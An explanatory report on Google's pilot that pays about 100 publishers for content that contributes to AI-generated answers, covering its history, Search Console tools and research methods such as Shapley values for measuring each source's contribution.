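# Google's AI contribution pilot: paying publishers for content used in AI answers

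## What the pilot is and how it came about

The AI contribution pilot is a test in which Google pays selected websites when their content contributes significantly to AI-generated answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app. About 100 publishers were receiving money by late September 2026, according to The Information's news report *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*, which cited unnamed people familiar with the tests.

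All three products use a large language model to write answers to questions. AI Overviews are the summaries that Google has placed at the top of some search results since May 2024. AI Mode is a conversational mode of Google Search that gives users a written answer with links and lets them ask follow-up questions. The Gemini app is Google's chatbot, separate from the search page. Publishers deal with the pilot through Search Console, Google's free tool that lets site owners see and manage how their pages appear in Search.

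The pilot pays publishers for content used in a process called grounding. A language model learns from a large body of text during training, and its knowledge is roughly limited to what that text covers. To answer a question about something recent or obscure, Google's systems first search the web, select some pages and pass their text to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer based on those pages. Any one page is a tiny part of the training text, but a grounded answer draws on only a handful of identifiable pages, so it is at least conceivable to estimate what each was worth to that answer.

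Grounding matters to publishers because it disrupts an older exchange. For most of the history of web search, sites let Google copy their pages into its search index, and Google sent them visitors in return. Sites made money from those visitors, mainly through advertising or subscriptions. A researcher at Brookings, the Washington think tank, argues that platforms always used this referral traffic to define what news was worth, and that publishers lost a great deal by accepting that definition.

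An AI answer can use a web page without sending its owner any visitors. *Google begins wide rollout of ads in AI overview search results* (Heinzl, 2024) describes a demonstration in which Google staff searched for how to get a grass stain out of jeans. The AI Overview gave instructions, followed by advertisements for two laundry products. Someone who reads that answer has little reason to open a laundry site, and Google gets the advertising money. Critics were already complaining about this in 2024.

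### Google's position on paying, 2024 to 2026

On 3 October 2024, as Google began its wide rollout of advertisements in AI Overviews in the United States, a company spokesperson said it would not share the revenue with publishers whose material AI Overviews cite. Cited sites could then expect only links. Although the pilot does pay publishers, it does not strictly reverse that position, because Google describes the payments as a reward for contribution and has not presented them as a share of advertising income.

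The first reported plan covered only news organisations. *Google Wants to Recruit News Outlets for AI Licensing Project*, published by PYMNTS, cites a July 2025 Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Google hoped to start a licensing project with about 20 national news outlets. In December Google announced AI deals with publishers including The Guardian, Der Spiegel and The Washington Post. Google avoided the word "licensing", as Tobitt noted in *Google IP boss* (2026), and said it was paying for extended display rights and for ways of delivering content.

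Google gave its fullest account of what it would and would not pay for on 13 January 2026, when Roxanne Carter, who leads on copyright in its public policy team, appeared before a UK House of Lords committee. The chair, Baroness Keeley, asked whether rights holders in the creative industries should receive payment or a share of revenue when AI systems use their works. Carter answered that when Google trains on material anyone can read online, "we do not believe that we should license that content". Keeley said this did not answer the question and asked it again. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026), Carter then said Google would pay for archives, specialised datasets, material held off the open web and content whose owners had opted out of training. She cited deals with the publisher Bloomsbury and with Imperial, which Google had made to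 include specific British content in its training data. Google's willingness to pay therefore depended more on whether it could get the material without a deal than on whether it would use the material for training.

The pilot fits neither side of that line because it pays for ordinary web pages, which Google can already reach, when its systems use them in an answer. Carter's reason for not paying does not apply here either. She told the committee that a model in training looks for statistical patterns and "is not an information retrieval system". Grounding is information retrieval, because the system fetches particular pages for what they contain.

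In *The Rundown*, Digiday, a trade publication on media and marketing, concluded from the hearing that Google remained unwilling to treat AI Overviews as a use of journalism that deserves payment. That is a reasonable inference from Google's conduct up to then, but it goes further than the testimony. When Keeley raised AI Overviews, she asked whether publishers could opt out of them, and Carter declined to answer in detail because the matter was under discussion with the UK's competition regulator. Digiday also attributed to Google a theory that an AI answer might call for payment if it includes a link or a publisher's name, but would not if it includes neither. Under the pilot, by contrast, publishers earn money when their content influences the text of an answer, but not for a link alone.

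Google described the pilot in June 2026 in *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, a statement of what the company does for the web by Markham Erickson, its vice-president for government affairs and public policy. Erickson listed three kinds of partnership. The first was with news publishers, through several programmes including the News AI pilot, a separate scheme of commercial agreements. The second was with websites beyond news. In a single sentence, Erickson wrote that Google was piloting a way to partner with sites whose content "meaningfully contributes" to the freshness and factuality of AI answers through grounding. The third was the purchase of specialised material that is not public. Erickson mentioned payment for the first and third kinds, but only partnering for the second. He did not name the scheme, and a reader could easily have missed that it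 involved money.

Erickson did not present this as a replacement for the older exchange. He wrote that Google still drives "billions of clicks to websites every day", but did not say how many come from AI answers and how many from ordinary results.

Google repeated the sentence about partnering, slightly altered, in a policy paper on AI regulation in the United States. Brooker (2026) reported on the paper on 29 June in *Google accepts need for ‘new value exchange’ with publishers*. Google was testing payments for open web pages at the time, but in the paper it judged that collaborations over specialised, non-public content were "the ones most likely to be sustainable for developers". Brooker also pointed to pressure from UK regulators, who had told Google that same month to give publishers control over how their content appears in AI answers.

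### How the pilot came to light

The tests probably began between autumn 2025 and mid-April 2026, months before anyone outside described them correctly. *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue In AI Contribution* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a passage from The Information in which a person close to Google said the tests started "less than a year ago". Counting back from the end of September 2026, that means autumn 2025 at the earliest. By mid-April 2026, Google's own help pages contained links to something called the "AI contribution pilot". Whether the tests were already running when Carter spoke to the Lords in January is unclear.

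The help-page links were the first public trace of the pilot. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Testing AI Contribution Report* (2026), a 13 April post on a site that covers the search industry, wrongly guessed that Google was testing a report on how often AI answers cite a site's pages. Its writer had found no screenshots or description. The guess was reasonable because Microsoft already offered site owners such a report in Bing Webmaster Tools. In February, Google's John Mueller had responded to the idea of a similar report by saying he had nothing to announce.

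A full account appeared five months later, on 14 September, when Davies and Guaglione (2026) described the scheme for Digiday in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*. They drew on several industry sources and screenshots from inside Search Console. They called the scheme pay-per-value, meaning that payment depends on how valuable the content is judged to be to an answer, not on how often a system fetches it. Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?* describes such schemes as part of a wider move away from flat fees. Also on 14 September, Schwartz (2026) reported the feature in *Google tests paying publishers for using its content in AI Mode*, describing it as a test with a limited number of publishers.

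The closest thing to an announcement is Google's response to Digiday, in which the company confirmed that the scheme exists and called it a learning pilot at an early stage. Google said the purpose is to find out how it should reward good content, beyond sending sites visitors and giving them tools. It also referred Digiday to the June post. Without that referral, the connection between Erickson's vague sentence about partnering and the scheme in Search Console would be a guess. Calling the scheme a "learning pilot" leaves Google free to change the terms, widen it or drop it.

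On 29 September, The Information reported that the pilot included about 100 publishers, with payments ranging from under $1,000 over several months to more than $1 million a year. Trade sites repeated the figures the next day. In mid-October, MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) reported the expansion of Google's separate News AI pilot, which is not evidence that the contribution pilot also grew.

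### Who takes part

Davies and Guaglione learned that Google had approached at least dozens of publishers, but they could not confirm the number. The Information reported that Google was paying roughly 100 publishers. The two figures are compatible, but neither gives the share of invited publishers that accepted. The number of sites in the pilot could be higher than the number of publishers, since a publisher may own more than one website.

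The participants include publishers well outside the news business, among them sites on niche subjects with committed readers. Rijo (2026) mentions anime and gaming in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*.

Large publishers have been less receptive to the pilot than small and midsize ones. Google may well have been just as keen to recruit large publishers, but several of those it invited declined. According to Rijo's summary of The Information's report, they hoped that staying out would push Google towards a better offer.

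A large news group can hope to negotiate a contract like those that OpenAI and other AI companies have signed with major publishers, but a hobby site with a few staff has no such prospect. For a small site, the realistic alternative to the pilot is usually no payment. Tobitt reported that Lisa Nandy, then the UK's culture secretary, told the Lords committee on the day Carter appeared that AI deals were working very well for the bigger players and not necessarily for the smaller ones.

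Google chose which publishers to approach, and some of those with the most bargaining power then opted out. The hundred or so that remain are not a representative sample of the web, so a site unlike them could earn more or less than they do.

### What the public record rests on

Very little of what is known about the pilot comes from Google. The table sets out the main facts and who stands behind each.

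| Fact | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The pilot exists and is at an early stage | Google, in its response to Davies and Guaglione |
| Google is piloting partnerships with sites that help to ground AI answers | Google, in Erickson's post |
| Money depends on significant contribution, in three products | Google's help text, as Schwartz reproduced it |
| Participants see a monthly earnings figure in Search Console | Screenshots that Davies and Guaglione saw |
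| Google had approached at least dozens of publishers, and smaller ones were keener | Digiday's reporting, without named sources |
| About 100 publishers receive money | Unnamed people familiar with the tests, in The Information |
| Tests began less than a year before late September 2026 | One unnamed person close to Google, in The Information |
| Several larger publishers declined | The Information, as Rijo summarised it |

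The help text is the most reliable source for the rules because Google wrote it, but it describes what Google intends to reward and isn't evidence of how the system behaves in practice. The screenshots show that the earnings panel is real and displays a payout figure, but not how Google calculated that figure.

Nearly everything reported about the pilot's size and payments comes from a single report by The Information. Schwartz and Rijo both took the figure of 100 publishers from that report, so their articles do not confirm it. The Information gave its best-known figure, payments below 0.1% of advertising revenue, for several small and midsize sites. Schwartz's headline wrongly applied it to all the participants, and Rijo corrected the error the same day.

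The unnamed sources have interests too. A publisher holding out for a better offer benefits if the current one looks poor, and a person close to Google may prefer to describe the pilot as new and still improving. These motives don't make the accounts false, and Digiday's separate reporting agrees with The Information's on the main outline. Google's own text shows what it says it pays for, but reports of how many publishers it pays, and how much, rely for now on people whose identities and accounts outsiders can't check.

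## What earns money and how a publisher joins

Google sets out the pilot's rules in a help document that outsiders cannot open. Digiday has a copy, and *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces its main passages. Schwartz is not in the pilot and could not open the original, so the public wording of the rules comes from that one copy. That wording is more precise than anything Google has said publicly about the pilot.

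### The qualifying rule

A publisher earns money when its content "contributes significantly to the creation of AI-generated responses" that users see in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the Gemini app. Google says the pilot concerns the phase of generation in which web content can influence the answer. It does not pay for using a page to confirm facts in an answer it has already generated, or for linking to the page from that answer.

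The exclusion implies that a link can be added to an answer in two ways. Google's systems can fetch a page before the model writes and link to it because the model drew on it. They can also start from a finished answer and look for pages that agree with it. Neither the reader nor the site's owner can tell which happened.

Suppose someone asks AI Mode how to reach the hidden ending of a role-playing game. Before the model writes anything, Google's systems retrieve a walkthrough from a fan site and a post from a player's blog. The answer follows the walkthrough and links to it. It also includes a warning, found only in the blog post, not to sell a certain key, but it doesn't link to the blog. After the model writes the answer, Google's systems find an encyclopedia entry that mentions the same ending and add a link to it.

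If all these sites are in the pilot, the walkthrough earns money as long as Google counts its influence as significant. The encyclopedia entry earns nothing, although its link looks just like the walkthrough's. The blog post should also earn money if Google counts its influence as significant, even though the answer never mentions the blog, because the stated rule doesn't make payment depend on a link.

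Google doesn't define "significantly." Contribution can be calculated in several ways, and the public wording doesn't make clear whether Google has length or usefulness in mind. The blog post supplies only one sentence of a ten-sentence answer, so it hardly counts if contribution is judged by length. But that sentence may save the player from having to start again, which might make the post more useful than the walkthrough.

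Contribution is harder to judge when pages duplicate each other. A popular game has dozens of walkthroughs, and if Google's systems retrieve four with the same steps, the answer would probably have been the same without any one of them. Google could pay all four sites, split one payment among them or decide that none contributed significantly. Similarly, a page that repeats a fact the model already learned in training may be retrieved at the right stage without changing the answer.

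The help document's exclusion of fact-checking seems inconsistent with the June post, in which Erickson said that partner sites contribute to factuality. A page that helps catch an error in a finished answer surely improves the answer's factuality, yet it would earn nothing under the help document. The two are compatible if Erickson meant only pages that the model receives before it writes, and he did refer to grounding. But a publisher who had read only his post could reasonably expect to be paid for pages used to check finished answers as well.

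The public wording doesn't make clear whether the list of products includes the AI Overviews that Google shows in Discover, its mobile feed of suggested stories.

Even careful readers can confuse contribution with citation. In *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, Schwartz (2026) explained that payments depend on how much each source contributes, but used what Google cites as his example, even though he had reproduced the rule two weeks earlier.

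### From invitation to bank transfer

Google invites publishers to join the pilot, and no public source describes a way to apply. Invited publishers see a welcome screen in Search Console that summarizes the qualifying rule in one sentence.

The publisher then accepts the Program Terms, Google's contract for the scheme. In the help document, Google tells publishers to accept them "to start earning", which suggests that it won't pay for AI answers that used their pages before they accepted.

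Next, the publisher enters its payment details, which it can update later in the Search Console settings. From then on, its pages can accrue earnings, which Google owes but has not yet paid. The publisher can see how much its content has accrued over time and, separately, check the status of transfers to its bank account.

Google treats the accrued figure as an estimate and says the amount transferred may differ because of tax deductions and local payment thresholds. A payment threshold is normally the minimum balance a publisher must build up before a company pays it. The thresholds for the pilot are not public. If a site accrued $30 a month in a country where the minimum was $100, it could not be paid until the fourth month, when its balance would reach $120, and Google would deduct any tax it had to withhold.

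This matters little to a large publisher, but it could determine whether a small one receives any money in a given quarter, since The Information reported very small payments to some sites. Three months without a payment would not by itself mean that something had gone wrong.

A publisher can cancel at any time from the same settings. It is not known what then happens to a balance still below the threshold. Cancelling does not appear to keep a site's content out of AI answers, because the help document describes it only as ending participation in the pilot. A site that leaves may go back to supplying content for AI answers without pay, unless it also uses the Search generative AI control, a separate setting that lets a site stay out of Google Search's AI features.

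### The earnings panel

The "AI contribution" panel that Davies and Guaglione described shows the monthly figure and some earnings history, but doesn't break earnings down by page, search query or product.

A publisher with 5,000 articles and $400 in monthly earnings therefore can't tell whether one article earned nearly all of it or hundreds earned a little each. It also can't tell whether the money came from AI Overviews or the Gemini app. Google probably has more detailed figures than it shows. Google tells publishers in the help document that "your pages" accrue earnings, and it can hardly calculate a site's total without first judging which answers the site's pages influenced. It might do this for a sample of answers and scale up the result, in which case its figures for any single page would be rough.

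This lack of detail limits what participants can get from the pilot besides money. The Information's report, which Schwartz quotes, found that some publishers hope the pilot will teach them which material Google's AI systems find useful, so that they can produce more of it. Because they get one number a month, they can learn this only by experiment. A publisher could rewrite its buying guides in March, change nothing else and see whether April's total changes. But participants also told The Information that their payments vary from month to month without explanation, so a single rise or fall after a rewrite would be weak evidence that the rewrite caused it.

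### The generative AI performance reports

Search Console also has much more detailed figures on AI answers, which are not limited to the pilot. Google launched these "generative AI performance reports" on 3 June 2026. They count how often a site's pages appear in AI features but don't include earnings. Search Engine Roundtable at first confused them with the pilot.

A small group of UK site owners got the reports first. The reports had reached websites worldwide by 31 August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026), although a site with too little data may still not have one.

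The basic unit is the impression, which Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)* defines as one showing of a link to a site in an AI feature of Google Search. Site owners can group their impressions by page, country, device type and date. The finest time unit is an hour, according to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026).

If one AI answer links to two pages from the same site, the site's total rises by one impression, but each page gets its own impression in the table of pages, so the page counts can add up to more than the site's total. The table also stops at 1,000 rows, so the owner of a large site can't list every page in one view. Discover has a separate, stricter report that counts a link only when the user has scrolled it into view, according to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Discover)*.

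From June to November, the reports showed impressions but no clicks. On 1 December, Google began adding clicks and click-through rate, the share of impressions that led to a click (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). The same day, it announced two additions that were still to come: AI impression share, and query groups, which sort the searches behind a site's appearances into topics (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*). Google said it could not show individual searches for privacy reasons, because so many are unique.

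That privacy argument might also explain why pilot participants can't see earnings by query. But Google already gives site owners impressions by page, so the argument doesn't explain why participants can't see earnings by page.

| | Earnings panel | Generative AI performance reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Participants in the pilot | All sites with enough data |
| What it measures | Money accrued for contribution | Links shown and, since December 2026, clicks |
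| Products | AI Overviews, AI Mode, Gemini app | AI features in Search and Discover |
| Finest time unit | Month | Hour |
| Breakdown | None | Page, country, device |

### Comparing earnings with impressions

A participant can still compare earnings with AI impressions, most simply by dividing each month's earnings by the site's AI impressions in Search for that month. Suppose a site has 200,000 impressions and $100 in earnings in September, 260,000 impressions and $130 in October, and 250,000 impressions and $60 in November. It earned 50 cents per thousand impressions in September and October, but 24 cents in November.

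October's extra $30 came with a matching rise in visibility, so it needs no further explanation. In November, earnings fell by more than half even though links to the site appeared almost as often as before. The publisher can check whether different pages were getting the impressions, for example because interest had moved from its repair guides to its news. If earnings per thousand impressions fell whenever the news pages got most of the impressions, and recovered whenever the guides did, the publisher would have some reason to think that Google's systems draw more on the guides. It would need many months of data to show this convincingly.

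The publisher could not tell whether $60 was the correct amount, because several things could explain it. Google's systems may have added more of the site's November links after the answers were written, as they did with the link to the encyclopedia entry. Those links raise impressions but earn nothing. People may have asked the Gemini app fewer questions on the site's subjects, and the performance reports don't cover that app. Google may have lowered its rate, raised its bar for "significantly" or switched models. A mistake in Google's calculation would look the same to the publisher.

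Unlinked contributions cause the opposite mismatch. The blogger in the earlier example should earn money for the warning about the key but gets no impression for it, because an impression needs a link. A site that often shapes answers without being linked could have earnings that look too high for its visibility.

Even a perfectly steady ratio of earnings to impressions would not confirm that Google was applying its rule. The ratio would be steady if Google paid a flat sum for every link shown, which would contradict the help document. It would also be steady if a site's links and its influence rose and fell together, as they well might.

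Impressions also have problems as a measure. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) compared two periods across a set of websites and found that AI impressions in Search rose on every one, though he cautions that the sites are not a fair sample. If Google is showing AI features more often, a site's impressions can rise without any change in the value of its content, so lower earnings per impression would not necessarily mean that Google values the site less. He also points out that an AI Overview can contain a Top Stories box (a row of news headlines), and that Google's help pages don't make clear whether those links count as impressions. If they do, a news site could collect impressions from headlines that did not contribute to the written answer.

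Google doesn't yet provide the AI figures through the Search Console API, which other software uses to collect data, so participants have to export them by hand. Values that are unavailable on screen become zeros in the exported file, so a participant could mistake missing data for a day when nobody saw the site.

To check a payment properly, a publisher would need to know which answers its pages influenced, how much weight Google gave each page, and the price. Microsoft's AI report in Bing Webmaster Tools comes a little closer, since it includes the pages cited and the grounding queries, according to Search Engine Roundtable. But it counts citations, which don't show how much a page influenced an answer.

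### What Google has not made public

The full Program Terms are the most important missing document. Without them, outsiders don't know what rights a publisher grants by accepting, or whether it gives up any legal claim over Google's use of its content. They also don't know how much notice Google must give before changing the terms, or whether participants may discuss their earnings. An invited publisher can presumably read the terms before accepting and check these points, along with what happens to an unpaid balance after cancellation.

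Google hasn't disclosed how much a significant contribution earns. It is unclear whether there is a set rate, or whether a page earns more for an AI Overview that thousands of people see than for a Gemini answer that one person sees. The amount could also vary by country or subject. Google hasn't published the threshold for "significantly" either, so a site that earns nothing can't know whether it narrowly missed the threshold or Google never used its pages.

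Nothing public mentions a right to audit or appeal Google's calculation. If the terms don't include one, a publisher that disputes a payment can ask Google to review it, or it can leave the pilot.

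## How contribution to an AI answer can be measured

Google has not published its method for measuring contribution. Some participants still can't tell how it calculates their payouts, according to a report summarised in *Google AI Pilot Pays Some Sites Under 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Southern, 2026). Researchers have published several methods that could measure contribution, and Google may use one of them, a variant or something quite different. Any such method must take an answer and the pages the model had when it wrote it, and give each page a score.

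### From a question to an answer

Google has been more open about how its systems put an answer together. Its *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* (November 2026) describes the steps, and Schwartz's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (2026) reproduces the main passages.

When the player in the earlier example asks how to reach the hidden ending of a role-playing game, Google's systems first run an ordinary search and check that the ranked results are relevant to the question. The model may also run related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. Google's guide for site owners gives the example of a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds, which might lead to extra searches about herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals and preventing weeds. The game question might lead to one search for a walkthrough and another for items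 that a player can lose for good.

For AI Overviews, the model then receives snippets from the results, so a long article may be represented by a few sentences. The model writes the answer from these snippets and only afterwards cites and links to pages that support what the answer says, a step Google calls corroboration. Google's systems then choose which of the supporting links to show, weighing relevance, quality, clear layout and diversity of sources.

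To influence an answer, a page has to be among the results that Google's systems retrieve, and the model has to use it while writing. Google picks the links later, partly for reasons unrelated to influence. A page that shaped the answer could lose its link because the layout had no room for it.

In February, Resoneo (2026), which makes a browser extension for examining Google's results, could list all the pages used to ground an AI Overview. By July it no longer could. Without that list, an outsider can't repeat Google's measurement even with a good method, because the method requires knowing what the model was given.

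### Leaving one source out

The simplest way to measure a source's contribution is to remove the source, have the model answer again and see how much of the original answer is lost. Researchers call this leave-one-out.

Suppose Google's systems retrieve three pages for the game question. A and B are fan sites with the same walkthrough, and C is the blog post with the warning about the key. Someone grades the answer's quality from 0 to 1. Without any sources, the model has a little information about the game, and its answer scores 0.2. The walkthrough adds 0.4, but only once, because the second copy contains nothing new. The warning adds 0.2, so the answer scores 0.8 with all three pages.

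Write v(S) for the quality of the answer when the model has only the sources in the set S. The leave-one-out score of source i, where N is the full set of sources, is:

score of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Without A, the model still has the walkthrough from B, so the answer still scores 0.8 and A scores zero. B scores zero for the same reason. Without C, the answer's score falls to 0.6, so C scores 0.2.

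Leave-one-out correctly measures what would happen if A alone disappeared, but it is a poor basis for payment. The walkthrough is the most useful part of the answer, yet neither site that supplied it would earn anything. Ye and Yoganarasimhan point out in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) that a platform relying on the scores could drop both A and B as worthless, and would then lose everything the two had provided. The scores also add up to only 0.2, although the three pages together raised the answer's quality by 0.6.

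### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, deals with duplicates by considering every order in which the sources could have arrived. In each order, a source gets credit for what it adds to the sources before it. Its Shapley value is the average of those credits:

score of i = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(P with i) − v(P)]

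Here n is the number of sources and P is the set of sources that come before i in a given order. With three sources there are six orders.

| Order of arrival | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.2** | **0.2** | **0.2** |

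A comes before B in half the orders and gets the full 0.4 each time, so its average is 0.2. The three scores now add up to 0.6, the sources' combined contribution.

Economists like the Shapley value because it is the only rule that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total, sources that contribute equally get equal scores, a source that never adds anything gets zero, and scores from separate answers can be added together. The last condition matters for a scheme like the pilot, which has to combine many answers into one monthly figure.

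The example also shows that a site can score poorly when its facts are available elsewhere. If Google's systems retrieved four copies of the walkthrough, each of the four sites would score 0.1. The blog would still score 0.2, twice as much as each of them, although its warning adds only half as much to the answer as the walkthrough does. If Google also required a score of at least 0.15 for a contribution to count as significant, the four sites would earn nothing, even though together they supplied two-thirds of what the sources added.

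Publishing first doesn't raise a page's score under either formula. Suppose A's writer spent a week finding the hidden ending and B's writer copied the steps in an hour. A and B get the same score, because the answer is equally good with either page. A newspaper that breaks a story would be in the same position once other sites had rewritten it. A platform could add a bonus for original work, but it would need another way to identify the original.

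Duplicate sources are also normal. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents collected for a single query are prone to overlap. ("RAG" means retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for grounding.) A search engine retrieving the best matches for a question will naturally find several pages that say much the same thing.

### The cost, and cheaper estimates

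Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the model has to write an answer for every possible combination of sources, and each answer has to be graded. Three sources have eight combinations, including the one with no sources. Six have 64, and twenty have more than a million. Leave-one-out needs only 21 answers for twenty sources.

One way to cut the cost is to try a random selection of orders and average the results. Another, KernelSHAP, tries a random selection of combinations and fits a simple formula to the grades:

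v(S) ≈ b + the sum of w for each source in S

The constant b is the grade of the answer without sources, and each source's weight w is its estimated credit. KernelSHAP counts some combinations more heavily than others when it fits the formula, so the weights approach the Shapley values as it tries more combinations. But each combination still requires generating and grading another answer.

Patel, Zhou and Fanti avoid the repeated answers altogether in *MaxShapley* (2025). In their method, a language model splits the finished answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is then:

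v(S) = the sum, over all key points, of (weight of the point × the best rating any source in S has for it)

Because only the best rating counts for each point, the Shapley values are simple to calculate. If two walkthroughs support a key point with ratings of 0.9 and 0.6, each is credited with half of the first 0.6, which is 0.3. The higher-rated one is also credited with the remaining 0.3, for a total of 0.6.

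The researchers tested this on 295 questions with six candidate sources each, after two people had marked which sources were relevant. They measured agreement as the number of sources that both the method and the people picked, divided by the number that either picked. On MuSiQUE, one of the three question sets, MaxShapley scored 0.88 out of 1 while processing 5.4% of the text that the exact calculation required. KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as much text as MaxShapley to reach similar quality.

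That is a large saving, but the agreement score measures only whether a method finds the right sources. A payment scheme also has to get the size of each share right. The closest test of that compared MaxShapley's ranking of the sources with the exact calculation's. The match was strong on two question sets and moderate on MS MARCO, where the source texts were messier, like ordinary web pages, and the model had more trouble writing coherent answers.

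Even the exact calculation depends on accurate grading. Patel and colleagues found that a language model used as a grader gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that meant the same thing to human readers. An error of that size could easily exceed the difference in score between a useful page and a useless one. The order of the sources also affects the results. On 30 questions, agreement with the human labels was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first than when the researchers shuffled them. The researchers therefore shuffle the sources before each step.

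Ye and Yoganarasimhan use a different shortcut, Cluster Shapley, which groups sources with similar text, calculates each group's Shapley value and splits it evenly among the group's members. In the game example, it would group A and B, give the pair 0.4 and split that into 0.2 for each site, which matches the exact result. However, a page with one valuable extra detail could be grouped with near-copies and get no more than they do.

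The researchers tested Cluster Shapley on Amazon reviews of 24 products, with two questions for each product and eight reviews for each question. It reached a given accuracy with far fewer gradings than random sampling or KernelSHAP. They also tried two rules that needed almost no computation. Splitting the value equally among the sources missed the exact Shapley values by more than 150% on average, and splitting it by relevance to the question missed them by more than 30%. These gaps are not independent evidence that the rules are unfair, and the results may not carry over to web pages, which may overlap in different ways than short product reviews do.

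Google runs the model, so it can look inside it, which most outside researchers cannot do. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and these probabilities can reveal a source's influence without anyone grading an answer. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) marks each source with an identifier and tracks the score the model gives each identifier as it writes. In *Attributing Response to Context* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues identify the sentences that matter using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, with no extra training of the model.

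Google could also measure only a sample of answers, as Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest for platforms with millions of queries. Sampling would be fair on average, but payments to small sites could vary widely from month to month even if the method were correct. Suppose a site influences 50 answers a month and Google checks one answer in a hundred. In about 60% of months, Google would check none of the 50 and the site would appear to have contributed nothing. In the other months, each checked answer would count as 100. No public evidence shows that the pilot works this way.

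### Why counting citations is not enough

Counting how often an answer cites each page would take much less work, but a model can cite a page it didn't use. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates this with a question about the capital of Germany. One model takes the answer from document 1 and cites that document. Another produces the answer from its training, then looks for a document that agrees, and may end up with the same citation. The citation is correct in both cases, but the document contributed to the answer only in the first.

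Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how loosely citations are tied to sources in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They gave a model five passages and had it answer a question with one citation per sentence. Then they copied four words from one sentence of the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

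This happened for 9% to 15% of the sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web text. The researchers changed only the four words, so those words must have caused the switch. Three models that other teams had trained from the same base to search and answer correctly did no better overall. This is unsurprising, because their training rewarded right answers regardless of where they came from.

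The researchers interpret the result to mean that roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions was unfaithful. The test shows that they could move that many citations with a trivial edit, which doesn't quite prove that those citations were false to begin with. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and Google's probably aren't. The low figure for web text is more relevant to Google, though it comes from a single set of questions.

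One analysis found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources (Petrova, 2026, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*). A scheme that paid for every link would therefore sometimes pay a site for a claim that its page doesn't support.

Checking sources after the answer is finished can remove some that played no part in it. *MegaMem* (2026), a system for searching very large collections of text, uses a separate step to compare the finished answer with the documents the model received and keep only those that directly support the answer. This cut the average number of reported documents from 5.00 to 2.31 without changing the quality of the answers. However, the step can't distinguish a document the model used from one that merely agrees with the answer.

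MaxShapley has the same weakness. It rates how well a source supports the finished answer, so a page can score well for a point the model would have made anyway. Google says it pays for influencing an answer, not for confirming one afterwards. To apply that rule strictly, Google would need a method that removes sources or looks inside the model while it writes.

### What the model already knew

In the game example, the model scored 0.2 without any sources, and no site got credit for that 0.2. Patel and colleagues also subtract the score without sources in their version of the exact calculation. This is reasonable, because the retrieved pages didn't contribute to that score, but it can change the results a lot.

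If Google trains a new model on pages that include the walkthrough, and that model scores 0.6 with no sources, then A and B add nothing and score zero under both leave-one-out and the Shapley value. C still scores 0.2, because the warning isn't in the training data. But MaxShapley doesn't deduct what the model can answer without sources, so A and B would still share the full credit for the walkthrough.

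If Google does make the deduction, a site whose facts a model has already learned would get less credit when Google's systems retrieve its pages. The site also wouldn't be paid for the training if its pages were freely available, because Google is unwilling to pay for training on such pages. Pages about recent events would lose less credit, at least until a newer model may have learned their facts. So would pages on subjects too obscure for a model to remember reliably, which may be partly why niche sites are among the participants.

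### What counts as value

So far, value has been assumed to mean the quality of the answer. Google could measure that in several ways. Ye and Yoganarasimhan mention user ratings, grades from a second language model, and signs of satisfaction such as clicks or time spent reading. A platform can also combine measures and choose how to weight them.

Google may instead be measuring how much a page changed the text, for instance by keeping the answer fixed and checking how much less likely the model would have been to write it without that page. The two measures would differ most for bad sources. A page with a confident but wrong route to the hidden ending could determine most of the answer, so it would score high on influence even though it made the answer worse. The public wording doesn't establish which measure Google uses. The help document's phrase about contributing to "the creation" of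 responses fits influence better, but Digiday's description of payment for value fits quality.

A document can get a negative score under any measure of quality if it makes the answer worse. Ye and Yoganarasimhan say this is rare in practice, and suggest that a platform leave such a document out of that answer and pay nothing for it.

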